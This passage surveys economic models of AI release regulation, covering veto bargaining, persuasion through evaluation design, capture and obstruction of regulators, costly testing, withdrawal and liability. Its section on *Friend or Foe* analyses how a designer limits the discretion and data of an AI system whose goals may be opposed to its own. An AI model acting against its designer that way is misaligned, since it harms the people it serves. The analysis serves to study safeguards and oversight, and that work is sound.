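
A developer can sometimes avoid this by making a small offer first. Suppose the regulator is either permissive, with an ideal of 0.7, or cautious, with an ideal of 0.4, and the chance that it is permissive is 3/4. Both sides' losses are proportional to the distance from their ideals. The developer could offer 0.8, which both types would accept, but it would prefer a menu of 0.4 and 1. The cautious regulator would choose 0.4, and the permissive one would be willing to take 1 because both options are 0.3 from its ideal. The average scope would then be 0.85.

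The developer cannot achieve this by asking for 1 first. If the regulator refused, the developer would offer 0.8 next, and a permissive regulator would rather wait for that. So the developer begins with an offer just below 0.4, which a cautious regulator accepts. A permissive regulator refuses because it expects an offer of 1 in the next period and likes that about as much as the first offer. The developer learns from the refusal that the regulator is permissive, and then has no reason to offer less than 1. As the two sides become more patient, the average scope approaches 0.85.

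Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. It has no counterpart in ordinary sales because no buyer thinks a price is too low, whereas a permissive regulator may find a release too narrow. They prove that a patient proposer can do almost as well as if it could commit to its future offers. The main conditions are that the veto holder has squared losses and that the best menu runs from some minimum up to 1. But the skimming equilibrium often exists alongside the leapfrogging one, so the outcome depends on which pattern both sides expect. Ali and colleagues call these expectations norms and suggest laboratory experiments to find out which ones people adopt.

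Leapfrogging also requires accepted offers to be final. This is doubtful for AI releases, because a developer with approval for restricted access can apply for wider access a few months later. By accepting the first offer, a cautious regulator would reveal its preferences and change the status quo, which could weaken its position in the next round. Ali and colleagues mention renegotiation as a useful extension but leave it out of their model.

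### Persuading the veto holder

A developer can also try to change what the veto holder wants. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a case in which neither side initially knows the veto holder's ideal point, which may depend on facts that a study could reveal. The proposer designs the study and must report the result truthfully. With squared losses, the veto holder accepts any offer up to twice its expected ideal point, whatever else it believes.

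The developer can benefit greatly when the veto holder is also unsure of its own ideal. If that ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it averages 1/2, and a veto holder that knows only this will accept an offer of 1. A veto holder that privately knew its ideal would reject that offer half the time, so the developer should provide no information.

Information becomes useful when the regulator may oppose any release. Suppose the regulator's ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that it would refuse every positive offer if its ideal were negative. The average ideal is zero, so without a study the regulator accepts nothing. The developer's expected loss depends on the study.

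| What the study reveals | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 |
| The exact ideal, to the regulator only | 0.704 |
| The exact ideal, to both sides before the offer | 0.583 |
| Only whether the ideal is above −1/3 | 0.407 |

The last study, which has only two results, pass and fail, is the best possible one for the developer. After a pass, the regulator's ideal averages 1/3, so the regulator accepts an offer of 2/3. In half of these cases, a regulator that knew its exact ideal would have rejected that offer. A pass is just persuasive enough to secure approval, and on average the regulator gains nothing from the release compared with the status quo. Kim and colleagues show that when the veto holder has squared losses and the proposer is risk-averse, the proposer can always do its best with a single offer and either no information or a pass-or-fail study. Offering a menu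 or adjusting the offer to the result would not help.

This is a reason to be careful about AI release evaluations with a single pass mark chosen by the developer. The developer may report the results honestly while the threshold hides the differences that matter most to the regulator. The strategy depends on the developer committing to the study before it knows the answer. If the developer already knew the regulator's ideal point and simply made claims about it, the regulator would have no reason to believe them, because this developer wants more access whatever the truth is.

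### When the options themselves are uncertain

The main limitation of Kartik and colleagues' model, when applied to AI, is its assumption that the developer has no private information about risk and would learn nothing about risk from v. Giving the veto holder a full menu works well under those assumptions. But if the developer has evidence that the regulator lacks, the same menu gives the decision to the party that knows less about the AI model. The menu may also reveal the developer's doubts about safety. In the earlier release example, the regulator inferred such doubts from a request for restrictions, and it could do the same from a menu that included restricted versions.

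In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), the proposer again has private information, this time about which options are viable and what each would be worth to both sides, rather than about test results. The proposer also knows the veto holder's preferences, but not whether the veto holder can evaluate the proposal. For AI, the options could be different configurations of a model, which a regulator may or may not have the staff to assess.

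In their example, an option of type x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the veto holder, and the status quo is worth zero to both. x follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so about 86 per cent of options benefit both sides. If the veto holder can never evaluate a proposal, the proposer always picks the option with the highest x. With three options, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, so the veto holder gains on average and should approve. With four, it averages 2.08, so the veto holder loses on average and should reject everything.

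Suppose now that there are eight options and a one-in-four chance that the veto holder can evaluate the proposal. In equilibrium, a veto holder that cannot evaluate it approves only about 17 per cent of the time. If it always approved, the proposer would too often choose an option that benefited only itself. If it always rejected, the proposer could get approval only from a veto holder able to evaluate proposals, so it would choose options that benefited both sides, and the uninformed veto holder would then do better to approve. The proposer puts forward an option that benefits both sides in 84 per cent of cases, yet only 34 per cent of proposals pass.

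Both sides would do better if someone chose one of the eight options at random. The proposer's expected payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the veto holder's from 0.10 to 1.03. Improving the veto holder's ability to evaluate proposals also helps both sides, up to a point. At first the proposer behaves no better, but more of its proposals pass. An AI developer could therefore gain from helping a regulator understand its models, even though the regulator would then catch more of its self-serving proposals. Ali and colleagues find that offering a menu of options can also help both sides if it includes enough of the viable ones, but a narrow menu can make approval less likely than a single proposal would.

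In other models, the party that can refuse also has expertise. Kartik and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Saran and a 2021 paper by Amador and Bagwell, in which the delegating party's preferences depend on what the other party knows. Amador and Bagwell apply their model to a regulator that cannot use payments and a monopolist with uncertain costs. In such a setting, giving the other party discretion can both draw on its knowledge and keep it from walking away.

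Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, let the agent's outside options depend on its private information. In a standard delegation problem with a constant bias and a log-concave density, they find that the principal gives the agent more discretion when those options improve. This would fit an AI developer that could reject every permitted form of release and launch its model in another country instead. A legislature would then have to permit more than the developer's bias alone would justify. Under a regulatory veto, however, the power to refuse belongs to the regulator, who lacks the developer's private information.

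## Choosing a veto holder whose preferences are unknown to the principal

A developer that cannot predict a regulator can offer it a menu. A legislature faces similar uncertainty earlier, when it decides whether to give an outside party a veto over AI releases. That party may be faithful, meaning that it shares the legislature's preferences, or it may be far too cautious or side with the developer. The case in which everyone knows the outside party's preferences is easier to analyze, so it comes first.

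### An intermediary with known preferences

Dessein identified cases in which a principal does best to hand control to an intermediary. In the example where all states are equally likely, suppose the developer's bias is 0.3. The principal then learns nothing from the developer's advice and loses 0.083 by deciding alone. Delegating fully to the developer gives a loss of 0.090. If an uninformed intermediary with a bias of 0.15 decides instead, the developer can credibly tell it whether the state is above or below 0.2, because their preferences are only 0.15 apart. The intermediary then picks 0.25 if the state is below 0.2 and 0.75 if it is above. These actions are too high for the principal by 0.15 on average, but they vary with the state, and the principal's loss falls to 0.066.

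A principal that can commit to a cap of 0.7 does better still, with a loss of 0.054. *Optimal Delegation via a Strategic Intermediary* (Liang, 2013) combines the two devices. The principal gives an intermediary a list of permitted actions. The intermediary can shorten the list but not extend it, and the agent, who alone knows the state, chooses from what is left. Liang suggests an investment bank as the agent and the US Securities and Exchange Commission as the intermediary. For AI, a legislature might forbid publishing weights and let a regulator narrow the remaining options before the developer chooses.

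In this model, an intermediary whose bias lies between the principal's and the developer's does no harm. It prefers a higher cap than the principal does, so it leaves the principal's cap in place. An intermediary stricter than the principal can do harm. If the developer's bias is 0.1 and the intermediary's is −0.05, the principal wants a cap of 0.9 but the intermediary lowers it to 0.8. This raises the principal's loss from 0.0087 to 0.0100, the same as with no cap.

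The principal can recover most of this by leaving a gap in the list, permitting everything up to about 0.735 and one higher option, 0.865. If the intermediary removed the higher option, the developer would choose 0.735 in all the high states. On average, 0.735 is as far below what the intermediary wants in those states as 0.865 is above it, so the intermediary has no reason to remove 0.865. With this list, the principal's loss is 0.0090. If the intermediary is stricter still, the best list shrinks to two options, and eventually to one. Liang adds that the principal doesn't need to know the intermediary's bias very precisely, but must know its direction.

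Liang's intermediary has no evidence of its own. In the release example, the outside party does run a test, and a developer with a bias of 1 responds to the outside party's cutoff y with a cutoff of (1 − y)/2. Substituting this into the principal's expected value gives

V = (1 + y)³(1 − y)/8.

The formula does not depend on why the outside party chooses y, so it also gives the value of a veto holder that disagrees with the principal.

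| Veto holder | Its cutoff y | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0.125 |
| Has the developer's bias of 1 | 0.33 | 0.198 |
| Has a bias of 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.211 |
| Shares the principal's preferences | 0.56 | 0.209 |
| Puts the loss from an unsafe release at 4 instead of 2 | 0.76 | 0.164 |
| Puts that loss at 6.1 | 0.84 | 0.125 |
| Blocks everything | 1 | 0 |

The best veto holder is slightly more lenient than the principal. One with a bias of 0.2 chooses a cutoff of 0.50, which a faithful veto holder could promise to use but would not choose on its own. The gain over a faithful veto holder is tiny, and the more striking result in the table is that the principal can tolerate a lot of disagreement. A veto holder with the same preferences as the developer is still much better than delegation, because it adds a second test. One that overestimates the harm from an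 unsafe release by a factor of three is about as good as delegation.

### Obstruction and capture

Suppose the principal doesn't know what kind of veto holder it is appointing. The worst kinds ignore the evidence. An obstructive veto holder blocks everything, and a captured one approves whatever the developer proposes. The developer doesn't know which kind it faces either.

Suppose the veto holder is obstructive with probability r and faithful otherwise. The developer's proposal matters only if the veto holder is faithful, so both sides behave as if the developer were sure it was faithful. The veto is therefore worth 0.209(1 − r), which exceeds the 0.125 from delegation only when r is below about 0.40.

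Capture changes the developer's behaviour. If the veto holder is equally likely to be captured or faithful, approval is weaker evidence that the model is safe, and the developer can rely on it less. The conditions for the two cutoffs become

x/(1−x) · [1 + (1−y²)]/[1 + (1−y)²] = 1 for the developer,

y/(1−y) · (1+x)/(1−x) = 2 for a faithful veto holder.

The solution is x ≈ 0.42 and y ≈ 0.45. The developer is much more careful than when it knows the veto holder is faithful, where its cutoff is 0.22, but less careful than when it decides alone. The principal gets 0.227 if the veto holder is faithful and 0.076 if it is captured, an average of 0.151. If the developer knew which kind it faced, the average would be 0.167. Some of the damage from capture therefore comes from the developer relying on a check that a captured veto holder doesn't perform.

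With this developer, capture lowers the value of the veto towards that of delegation, while obstruction can lower it well below that. This difference is specific to the example and disappears when the developer is more biased.

| Developer's bias | Delegation | Faithful veto holder | Half the possible veto holders obstructive | Half captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.104 | 0.151 |
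| 3 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.094 | 0.068 |
| 5 | −0.094 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.016 |

With a bias of 3, delegation is worth nothing, so any chance that the veto holder is faithful justifies the veto. With a bias of 5, even a veto holder certain to block everything is better than delegation. Capture is then the greater danger, and if its probability exceeds about 56 per cent, the principal would do better to ban release than to rely on the veto.

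The same reasoning applies to deadlines. If a proposal counts as approved unless the regulator objects in time, as under the US drug law of 1938, a regulator that does nothing lets every proposal through, as a captured one would, whereas without the deadline it would block them all, as an obstructive one would. A deadline therefore helps when the developer is only moderately biased and hurts when it is very biased.

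The principal can face both dangers at once. Suppose the veto holder has a 20 per cent chance of being obstructive, a 40 per cent chance of being captured and a 40 per cent chance of being faithful. With a developer bias of 1, the veto is worth 0.121, slightly less than the 0.125 from delegation, although neither danger alone would make the veto worse than delegation.

Capture can even help if the outside party's tests are poor. In the earlier case where its results were informative only 30 per cent of the time, a faithful veto holder was worth 0.117. If half the possible veto holders are captured, the value rises to 0.122, because a captured veto holder does not act on results that are mostly noise. A legislature that cannot fund competent testing should therefore expect little from protecting a regulator's independence.

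### When the developer's bias is unknown

The principal may instead be unsure about the developer. Suppose a share q of possible developers have a bias of 5 and the rest a bias of 1. Full delegation is then worth

0.125(1 − q) − 0.094q,

which is positive only while q is below 4/7. Above that, the principal would do better to ban release. As before, asking for advice doesn't change the threshold if the only options are release and no release.

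A faithful outside party with its own test makes the principal much less dependent on the developer's bias. When q is 1/2, delegation is worth 0.016 and the veto is worth 0.193. Knowing each developer's bias would let the outside party raise the veto's average value only to 0.195. The principal therefore has more reason to choose a veto when it is unsure about the developer, but less when it is unsure about the veto holder.

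This uncertainty can strengthen the case for advice more when there is a range of options. According to Garfagnini and colleagues, Marco Ottaviani showed in 2000 that cheap talk is better than delegation in Sobel and Crawford's model when the agent's bias is uncertain. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) also adds uncertain bias to this model, but claims only that the decision maker may prefer to keep control and ask for advice. Both results contrast with Dessein's.

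Suppose all states are equally likely and the developer's bias is either 0 or 0.6, with equal probability. Under full delegation, the principal's average loss is 0.180. If the principal asks for advice instead, a biased developer always makes the highest claim available. An unbiased developer makes the same claim in high states, so the principal can't ignore it and responds with an action of about 0.586. Lower reports are fully credible because only an unbiased developer makes them. The principal's average loss with advice is 0.057. With a known bias of 0.3, the average of the two, the loss is 0.083 with advice and 0.090 with delegation. Uncertainty improves advice here because some developers have no reason to lie, and it makes delegation worse because the loss grows with the square of the bias.

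The comparison favours advice over delegation only if the principal cannot limit the developer's choice. A principal that delegates with a cap of 0.586 gets the same outcome as with advice, a loss of 0.057, because the biased developer always chooses the cap and the unbiased one chooses correctly below it.

An intermediary may help if it knows the developer better than the principal does. Liang, in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, considers a minister who doesn't know a junior official's bias and a senior official who does. The minister can restrict the junior directly or leave that to the senior. If the junior's bias is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1/2, a single cap for all juniors leaves the minister with a loss of 0.046. A senior who shares the minister's preferences can fit the cap to each junior, which reduces the loss to 0.042. Liang finds that this advantage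 lasts until the senior's bias reaches 1/5, but that limit looks too high, because under the same assumptions a senior with a bias of only 0.1 and the full range of actions available leaves the minister with a loss of 0.049. An AI regulator with long experience of a company could help in this way if that experience hasn't brought its preferences much closer to the company's.

A principal might also keep the decision and consult both the developer and an outside evaluator. Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who can consult an adviser with similar aims, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. If the leader is consulting both and the informed adviser's bias increases, the leader may have to drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias increases further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. When the leader is unsure how biased the informed adviser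 is, a greater chance that this adviser is aligned can justify consulting both. An evaluator that only advises could therefore make a developer less candid, and the legislature should count that as a drawback.

### Planning for the best and worst cases

The thresholds of 0.40 and 4/7 are useful only to a principal that can estimate how many veto holders are obstructive or how many developers are very biased. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Annie Liang, 2026) does not require such estimates. (Pinghan Liang wrote the papers on intermediaries.) The agent in *Friend or Foe* is an AI system, not a company or regulator, and it decides which individuals receive a treatment. Its preferences may be identical to its designer's or exactly opposed to them. The designer judges each arrangement by a weighted average of its payoffs in the best and worst cases.

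In their example, a treatment helps 4/9 of patients and harms the rest. The payoff is +1 for treating someone it helps, −1 for treating someone it harms, and 0 for treating nobody. The designer fixes the share of patients the system may treat and limits the data it may use to choose them. If the system may treat 4/9 of patients using any data, an aligned system treats only patients who benefit, and the payoff is 4/9. A misaligned system treats only patients who are harmed, and the payoff is −4/9. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 values this arrangement at −1/9 and would rather treat nobody.

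The designer can do better by restricting the data. Suppose that at least a third of the patients in any group the system can tell apart would benefit from treatment, and that the system may treat only 1/6 of all patients. The best case is then worth 1/6. In the worst case, a third of the treated patients still benefit, so the payoff is −1/18, and the weighted average is +1/36. The designer lets the data identify patients who are certain to benefit, which helps an aligned system, but not patients who are certain to be harmed, which would help a misaligned one. When most patients would benefit from treatment, the best restriction is the reverse.

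With several groups of patients, the designer relies on the system most where the designer's own information is least decisive. Fudenberg and Liang consider three groups, in which the treatment helps 10, 44 and 70 per cent of patients. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, it withdraws the system's discretion first over the 10 per cent group, where the designer would treat nobody if it decided alone, then over the 70 per cent group, and last over the 44 per cent group, which is closest to one half.

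Fudenberg and Liang do not discuss release decisions, but a legislature could judge a veto in the same way. If the developer's bias is 1 and the legislature fears only obstruction, it should create the veto when it gives the worst case a weight below 0.40. This equals the earlier threshold for r, but the weight reflects how cautious the legislature is, so the legislature doesn't need to estimate how common obstruction is.

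The law could also limit the share of proposals a veto holder may reject, like the limit on how many patients the system may treat. Suppose half the possible veto holders are obstructive and every veto holder must approve at least half of the proposals it receives. If an obstructive veto holder chose which proposals to approve at random, the veto would be worth 0.123 instead of 0.104. It would be worth more if the obstructive veto holder approved the models with the best test results, as an official who worried about harm presumably would. A faithful veto holder would approve about 62 per cent of proposals anyway, so the rule would not affect it. But a quota needs many decisions, and a regulator of the most capable AI models may see only a few each year. A developer could also submit models it had no wish to release, to use up the regulator's rejections.

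### Learning from a record of decisions

A legislature could appoint a veto holder, learn about its preferences from its decisions and replace it if necessary. In the example, a single approval proves that a veto holder is not obstructive. A rejection is weaker evidence of obstruction, because a faithful veto holder also rejects about half of the proposals it receives. Three rejections in a row raise the chance of obstruction from 40 to 84 per cent.

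However, a veto holder that knows it is being observed may change its behaviour. Suppose there is initially a 30 per cent chance that the veto holder is obstructive. The veto is then worth 0.146, compared with 0.125 for delegation, so the principal creates it. One rejection raises the chance of an obstructive veto holder to 46 per cent and lowers the veto's value to 0.113, so the principal would abolish it. A faithful veto holder can foresee this, and it shares the principal's preferences. It knows that each future release is worth 0.209 with its veto and 0.125 without, so it has reason to approve a doubtful model to keep its power.

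With one further release at stake, the veto holder would approve a model with a 64 per cent chance of being safe, slightly below its usual requirement of two thirds. With ten at stake, it would approve one with only a 39 per cent chance. It would be acting in what it believed to be the principal's long-term interest, but at first its decisions would look much like those of a captured regulator. If the principal mainly fears capture, a faithful veto holder may instead block a sound model to prove its independence.

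Unfaithful veto holders can also manipulate their records. An obstructive one might approve a harmless minor update, and a captured one might reject a model the developer cares little about. Garfagnini and colleagues mention separate research on experts who care about their professional reputation. Their own model leaves reputation out because, like the release example, it has only one decision.

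The principal could reduce these problems by committing to keep the veto holder for a fixed term regardless of its decisions, but a bad appointment would then last longer. The principal could also judge the veto holder by the test results behind each decision instead of counting approvals. Outcomes provide better evidence about approvals than about vetoes. If an approved model causes harm, the legislature may learn that the approval was a mistake, but nobody observes how a blocked model would have behaved after release. The legislature is therefore more likely to detect a captured regulator than an obstructive one, even when obstruction does more damage.

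## Testing before release, audit and withdrawal afterwards

In the earlier sections, the developer and the outside party already had their test results and paid nothing for them. In practice, someone has to pay for each further test and decide when the evidence is sufficient. A developer that pays for testing will stop when another test would cost more than the developer expects to gain from it, and that point depends on how much evidence the regulator demands.

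Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this problem with drug trials as their main application. They start from a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald solved in 1945, in which one person pays for tests and makes the final decision. They divide these roles between an informer, who runs and pays for the tests, and an evaluator, who approves or rejects. For AI, the informer would be the developer and the evaluator would be a regulator, though the paper doesn't discuss AI.

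The developer and the evaluator start with the same probability that the product is good. Both see the test results, which arrive as a noisy stream that drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad. Approval is final, and the developer gains a fixed amount from it whether or not the product is good. The evaluator gains from a good product, loses from a bad one and pays nothing for the tests. Both prefer a good outcome sooner.

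A single decision maker does best to keep testing until the probability that the product is good reaches either an upper point, where it approves the product, or a lower point, where it gives up. When a developer and an evaluator share the problem, the developer always controls the lower point, because nobody can make it pay for tests it no longer wants to run. The upper point depends on the evaluator's powers, and Henry and Ottaviani compare three possibilities.

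Under informer authority, the developer can ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must say yes or no. The evaluator still has a veto but cannot ask for more tests. The developer stops testing as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve, so the evaluator gains nothing on average, as with the pass-or-fail study in Kim and colleagues' model.

An evaluator that can send the developer back for more tests requires stronger evidence for approval, because it benefits from the extra evidence and the developer pays for it. The developer expects this and gives up sooner when results are poor. The evaluator therefore gets more evidence about promising products and less about doubtful ones.

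An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance will choose a lower bar than one that can keep asking for more evidence. Lowering the bar slightly barely hurts the evaluator, which was nearly indifferent to its exact level, and it keeps the developer testing for longer. Both are therefore better off when the evaluator commits.

### When costly testing favours the developer

The release example shows how the comparison depends on cost. The regulator has the principal's payoffs and the prior is still 1/2, so the regulator is willing to approve at 2/3. The developer now gains 0.5 from any release. The example assumes that neither side minds delay, which keeps the algebra short.

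The unit of cost is a round of tests that continues until the probability of safety has moved from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3. If a round costs C on average, testing from 1/2 to any pair of stopping points costs C/0.231 times the average value of

(2q − 1) ln[q/(1 − q)]

at the probability q where testing stops. With stopping points s and S, the developer reaches the upper one with probability (1/2 − s)/(S − s). It chooses s to maximise 0.5 times that probability minus the cost of testing.

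The joint value in the table adds the payoffs of the regulator and the developer, including the cost of tests. Henry and Ottaviani use this measure for social welfare.

| Cost of a round | Developer authority: stopping points | Joint value | Committed regulator: stopping points | Joint value | Best possible joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 and 0.67 | 0.327 | 0.13 and 0.98 | 0.520 | 0.564 |
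| 0.05 | 0.21 and 0.67 | 0.225 | 0.33 and 0.83 | 0.226 | 0.270 |
| 0.12 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.130 | 0.41 and 0.75 | 0.097 | 0.130 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.67 | 0.069 | 0.45 and 0.71 | 0.044 | 0.080 |

When tests cost little, the committed regulator does much better than developer authority, because it insists on near certainty and the developer can afford to supply it. Slightly above a cost of 0.05, developer authority becomes the better option, and at 0.12 it achieves the best possible result. A regulator that cannot commit and loses nothing by waiting does worst of all. It would always ask for one more test, so the developer would not begin, and the joint value would be zero whatever the tests cost.

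Henry and Ottaviani prove the general result that developer authority gives the higher joint value when testing is costly enough, or at any testing cost if both players are impatient enough. One reason is that the developer ignores the regulator's gain from discovering that a doubtful product is good, so it always gives up too early, and a higher approval standard makes it give up even earlier. The other is that the regulator ignores both the cost of tests and the developer's gain from approval, so when tests are expensive it sets too high a standard even for promising products.

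The result depends heavily on counting the developer's profit as social welfare. Under developer authority, the regulator's payoff is zero in every row, and a third of the models it approves are unsafe. With commitment, its payoff is 0.414, 0.168, 0.064 and 0.026. A legislature that cares only about benefits and harms to the public should therefore prefer the committed regulator at every cost in the table. One that gives the developer's profit equal weight should switch to developer authority at a cost of about 0.05.

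A second condition is that the developer cannot hide results. The outcomes would be the same even if only the developer saw the results, provided it could prove what it disclosed and the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. An AI regulator would need to know how many evaluations a company had run. Otherwise, the company could keep testing and submit only the favourable results.

A regulator can also change its standard during testing. In a 2017 model by McClellan, the regulator does best by keeping its initial standard until the developer is about to give up. It then lowers the standard just enough to keep the developer testing, but never below the point where approval would harm the regulator. Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the developer authority is still better when testing costs are relatively high, even if the regulator can adjust its standard in this way.

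### The drug regulator's changing powers

Henry and Ottaviani match their arrangements to stages of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, a company could in effect market a drug whenever it wished. A council founded by the American Medical Association in 1905 screened drugs using the companies' evidence but could not demand more. This resembles developer authority. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people, a 1938 law gradually gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to ask for further evidence. After thalidomide was linked to birth defects, amendments in 1962 let the agency set standards before research began.

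On this reading, the 1962 change should have helped both patients and companies, because it let the agency commit. Whether either regime improved on the earliest one depends on the cost of trials and on drug prices. If patients pay the company a fixed price, developer authority is better than commitment when that price is above a certain level, and worse when it is below. A high price makes patients, or the doctors who act for them, reluctant to approve a drug, so giving them more power over approval blocks too many useful drugs.

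The regulator's aims also affect how much the developer tests. In the example, a regulator that counted the developer's 0.5 as a benefit would approve at a probability of 1/2, so the developer would submit the model untested and the joint value would be zero. A regulator that ignores profits requires a probability of 2/3, so the developer does some testing. A government that wants to maximise total welfare but cannot commit to a standard may therefore do better by leaving approval to a body that represents only the public.

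If the government can commit to a standard and counts the cost of research, it may want a *stricter* standard than it would without commitment. When prices are high, companies run more trials than the value of the information to society justifies, and a strict standard discourages them. For a product that looks very unpromising, the government should set the standard so high that nobody starts testing. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the agency's power to stop a trial on humans before it starts. In 2013 the agency put 8.9 per cent of 1,410 applications on hold and eventually authorised half of those.

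It is unclear which row of the table describes AI. Testing an AI model seems cheap, because evaluators don't have to recruit patients and can run many tests in parallel. But Amodei's remark about "costly delays" suggests that the developer's main expense is lost time on the market, and that expense can be large even when the tests are cheap.

### Withdrawal and liability

The analysis so far treats approval as final. In a later model, Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani let a regulator reverse an approval when new evidence arrives, to study the best mix of safety rules before and after approval. The release example shows how approval, withdrawal and liability can interact.

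Suppose again that the developer already has the test signal s at no cost, and that a regulator discovers every unsafe model and withdraws it after a quarter of the harm has occurred. The loss from an unsafe release falls from 2 to 0.5. The principal's best cutoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the value of the best rule rises from 0.167 to 0.333. Releasing every model would already be worth 0.25, so screening before release adds only 0.083, half of what it adds when nobody can withdraw a model. In this sense withdrawal is a substitute for approval, and it also makes the choice of decision maker less important. A developer with a bias of 1 would use a cutoff of 0.2, which gives the principal 0.320, almost as much as the best rule.

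Liability makes the developer weigh possible harm when it decides whether to release. Suppose it gains 1 from a safe release and must pay for any harm. If it pays for the full harm of 2, it chooses the principal's cutoff of 2/3 without any approval process. But a company can't pay more than it has, so if its assets are worth only 1, it behaves like a developer with a bias of 1, and the principal's value falls to 0.125. A regulator that could see the test results and veto the release would restore that value to 0.167.

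Withdrawal also makes liability effective again. When prompt withdrawal limits the harm to 0.5, the company can pay for all of it, so its cutoff is 1/3, which is what the principal wants. Withdrawal and liability are therefore complements in this case, and when both work, prior approval adds nothing.

These conclusions assume that somebody detects the harm, traces it to the right model and has the power to act. A developer whose revenue exceeds its liability will not withdraw the model voluntarily, and some industries face little liability. Henry and Ottaviani note that US pharmaceutical companies are largely shielded from liability unless they misrepresented their evidence, which is why they assume in their economic model that the company gains from approval whatever the truth about its drug.

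### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

Liability has another weakness if the developer sincerely believes that its AI is harmless. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this possibility. It is one of the few papers in this literature written about AI, and it has not yet passed peer review.

In the first of two periods, the developer can release its algorithm to everyone or release it only to a limited group of users, which the paper calls beta testing. The larger the group, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful the algorithm is. In the second period, the algorithm can be released to the whole population or withdrawn. The developer charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them, but most of the harm falls on others. The developer is also more optimistic than the regulator, and neither changes its mind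 merely because the other disagrees.

Economists would normally recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the regulator and the developer held the same beliefs, a tax on realised harm would lead the developer to make all the right decisions. The tax fails when their beliefs differ. In a simplified case, each user gains 1 per period, and the harm per user is either 0 or 4. The regulator considers these equally likely, so it expects a net loss of 1 per user. The developer thinks the chance of harm is one in ten, so it expects to pay only 0.4 per user in tax and keep 0.6, and it releases the algorithm to everyone at once.

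The regulator could instead charge for the harm that it expects, which is 2 per user in the first period. This stops the immediate release, but the developer then tests on too many people. Suppose the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share m of the population in the test, and both periods count equally. By the regulator's beliefs, a test is worth

−m + ½√m,

which is highest when m is 6.25 per cent. The developer thinks the test has a 90 per cent chance of revealing a harmless and profitable product, so it maximises −m + 0.9√m and tests on about 20 per cent. By the regulator's reckoning, this reduces the value of the policy from 0.063 to 0.023.

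An additional charge on testing could correct the developer's choice, but its size would depend on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator cannot observe that, and a developer could pay less by claiming to be more pessimistic than it is. With a single rate per user, the regulator can do no better than set the rate for the average developer, which makes it too low for some developers and too high for others.

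The two-stage rule avoids the problem by limiting quantities. The regulator first permits full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Otherwise it permits a test on up to a fixed number of users, 6.25 per cent of the population in the example, and then approves or withdraws the algorithm based on the results. Every optimistic developer wants to test on at least that many people, so each one tests up to the limit and the regulator doesn't need to learn the developer's beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this rule achieves the best possible outcome as the regulator judges it. They regard the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as the same kind of limited test.

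The paper's result does not rule out every tax. Its appendix shows that a tax confiscating all revenue unless the developer chose exactly the right number of users would work equally well, though such a tax is effectively a quantity limit. The rule also depends on no developer being more pessimistic than the regulator, because a limit cannot make a cautious developer test on more people.

For AI, the most important assumption is that the developer's optimism contains no information. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and treat the developer's different beliefs as honest disagreement. If the developer is right that the chance of harm is one in ten, immediate release in the example is worth 1.5 over the two periods, while the two-stage rule is worth 0.26. If the regulator is right, immediate release is worth −0.5 and the two-stage rule 0.06. A developer that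 knows more may have good reasons for its optimism, but the two-stage rule does not take them into account. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that payments for realised harm work well when the developer is much better informed, disagreement is limited and the courts can enforce liability.

### How the earlier version differs

An earlier working paper with the same title, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In that paper, the developer also chooses how novel its algorithm will be, and the harms of more novel algorithms are more uncertain. The developer and society have the same beliefs.

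In that model, mandatory testing followed by regulatory approval is not enough. The regulator can reject the worst algorithms, but the developer still ignores most of the harm from those that pass, so it builds an algorithm that is too novel. Making the developer pay for all harm achieves the best outcome without regulatory approval. If its liability cannot exceed its revenue, combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to that outcome, and the developer still needs no permission to release. The remaining loss comes from delaying algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately, and it is small when the test is short.

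The conclusions differ because each version leaves out the problem behind the other's conclusion. The 2023 version assumes that everyone agrees about the risks, so liability can work. The 2026 version assumes that the algorithm already exists, so an approval rule cannot distort what the developer builds. Neither version covers a developer that is too optimistic and also chooses how novel its next model will be. For that developer, liability alone would be too weak, and approval alone would leave it free to build models that are too risky. A regulator would probably need both, although neither version proves this.

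### Choosing when to inspect

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) separates the choice of when a rule applies from the choice of when a regulator checks it. Its main example is a lender that trains an algorithm to decide who gets credit, while a regulator also cares about fairness or financial stability.

A rule that applies before training, such as a ban on using certain data, is simple but cannot take account of the algorithm that training later produces. A rule about outcomes, such as a limit on defaults, applies after deployment. Outcomes depend partly on who applies for loans and on the state of the economy, so a lender can be punished for bad luck. Between training and deployment, the regulator can examine the algorithm the lender chose and block it before it harms anyone. The regulator cannot examine a human loan officer in the same way, because nobody can fully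 describe the officer's future decisions in advance.

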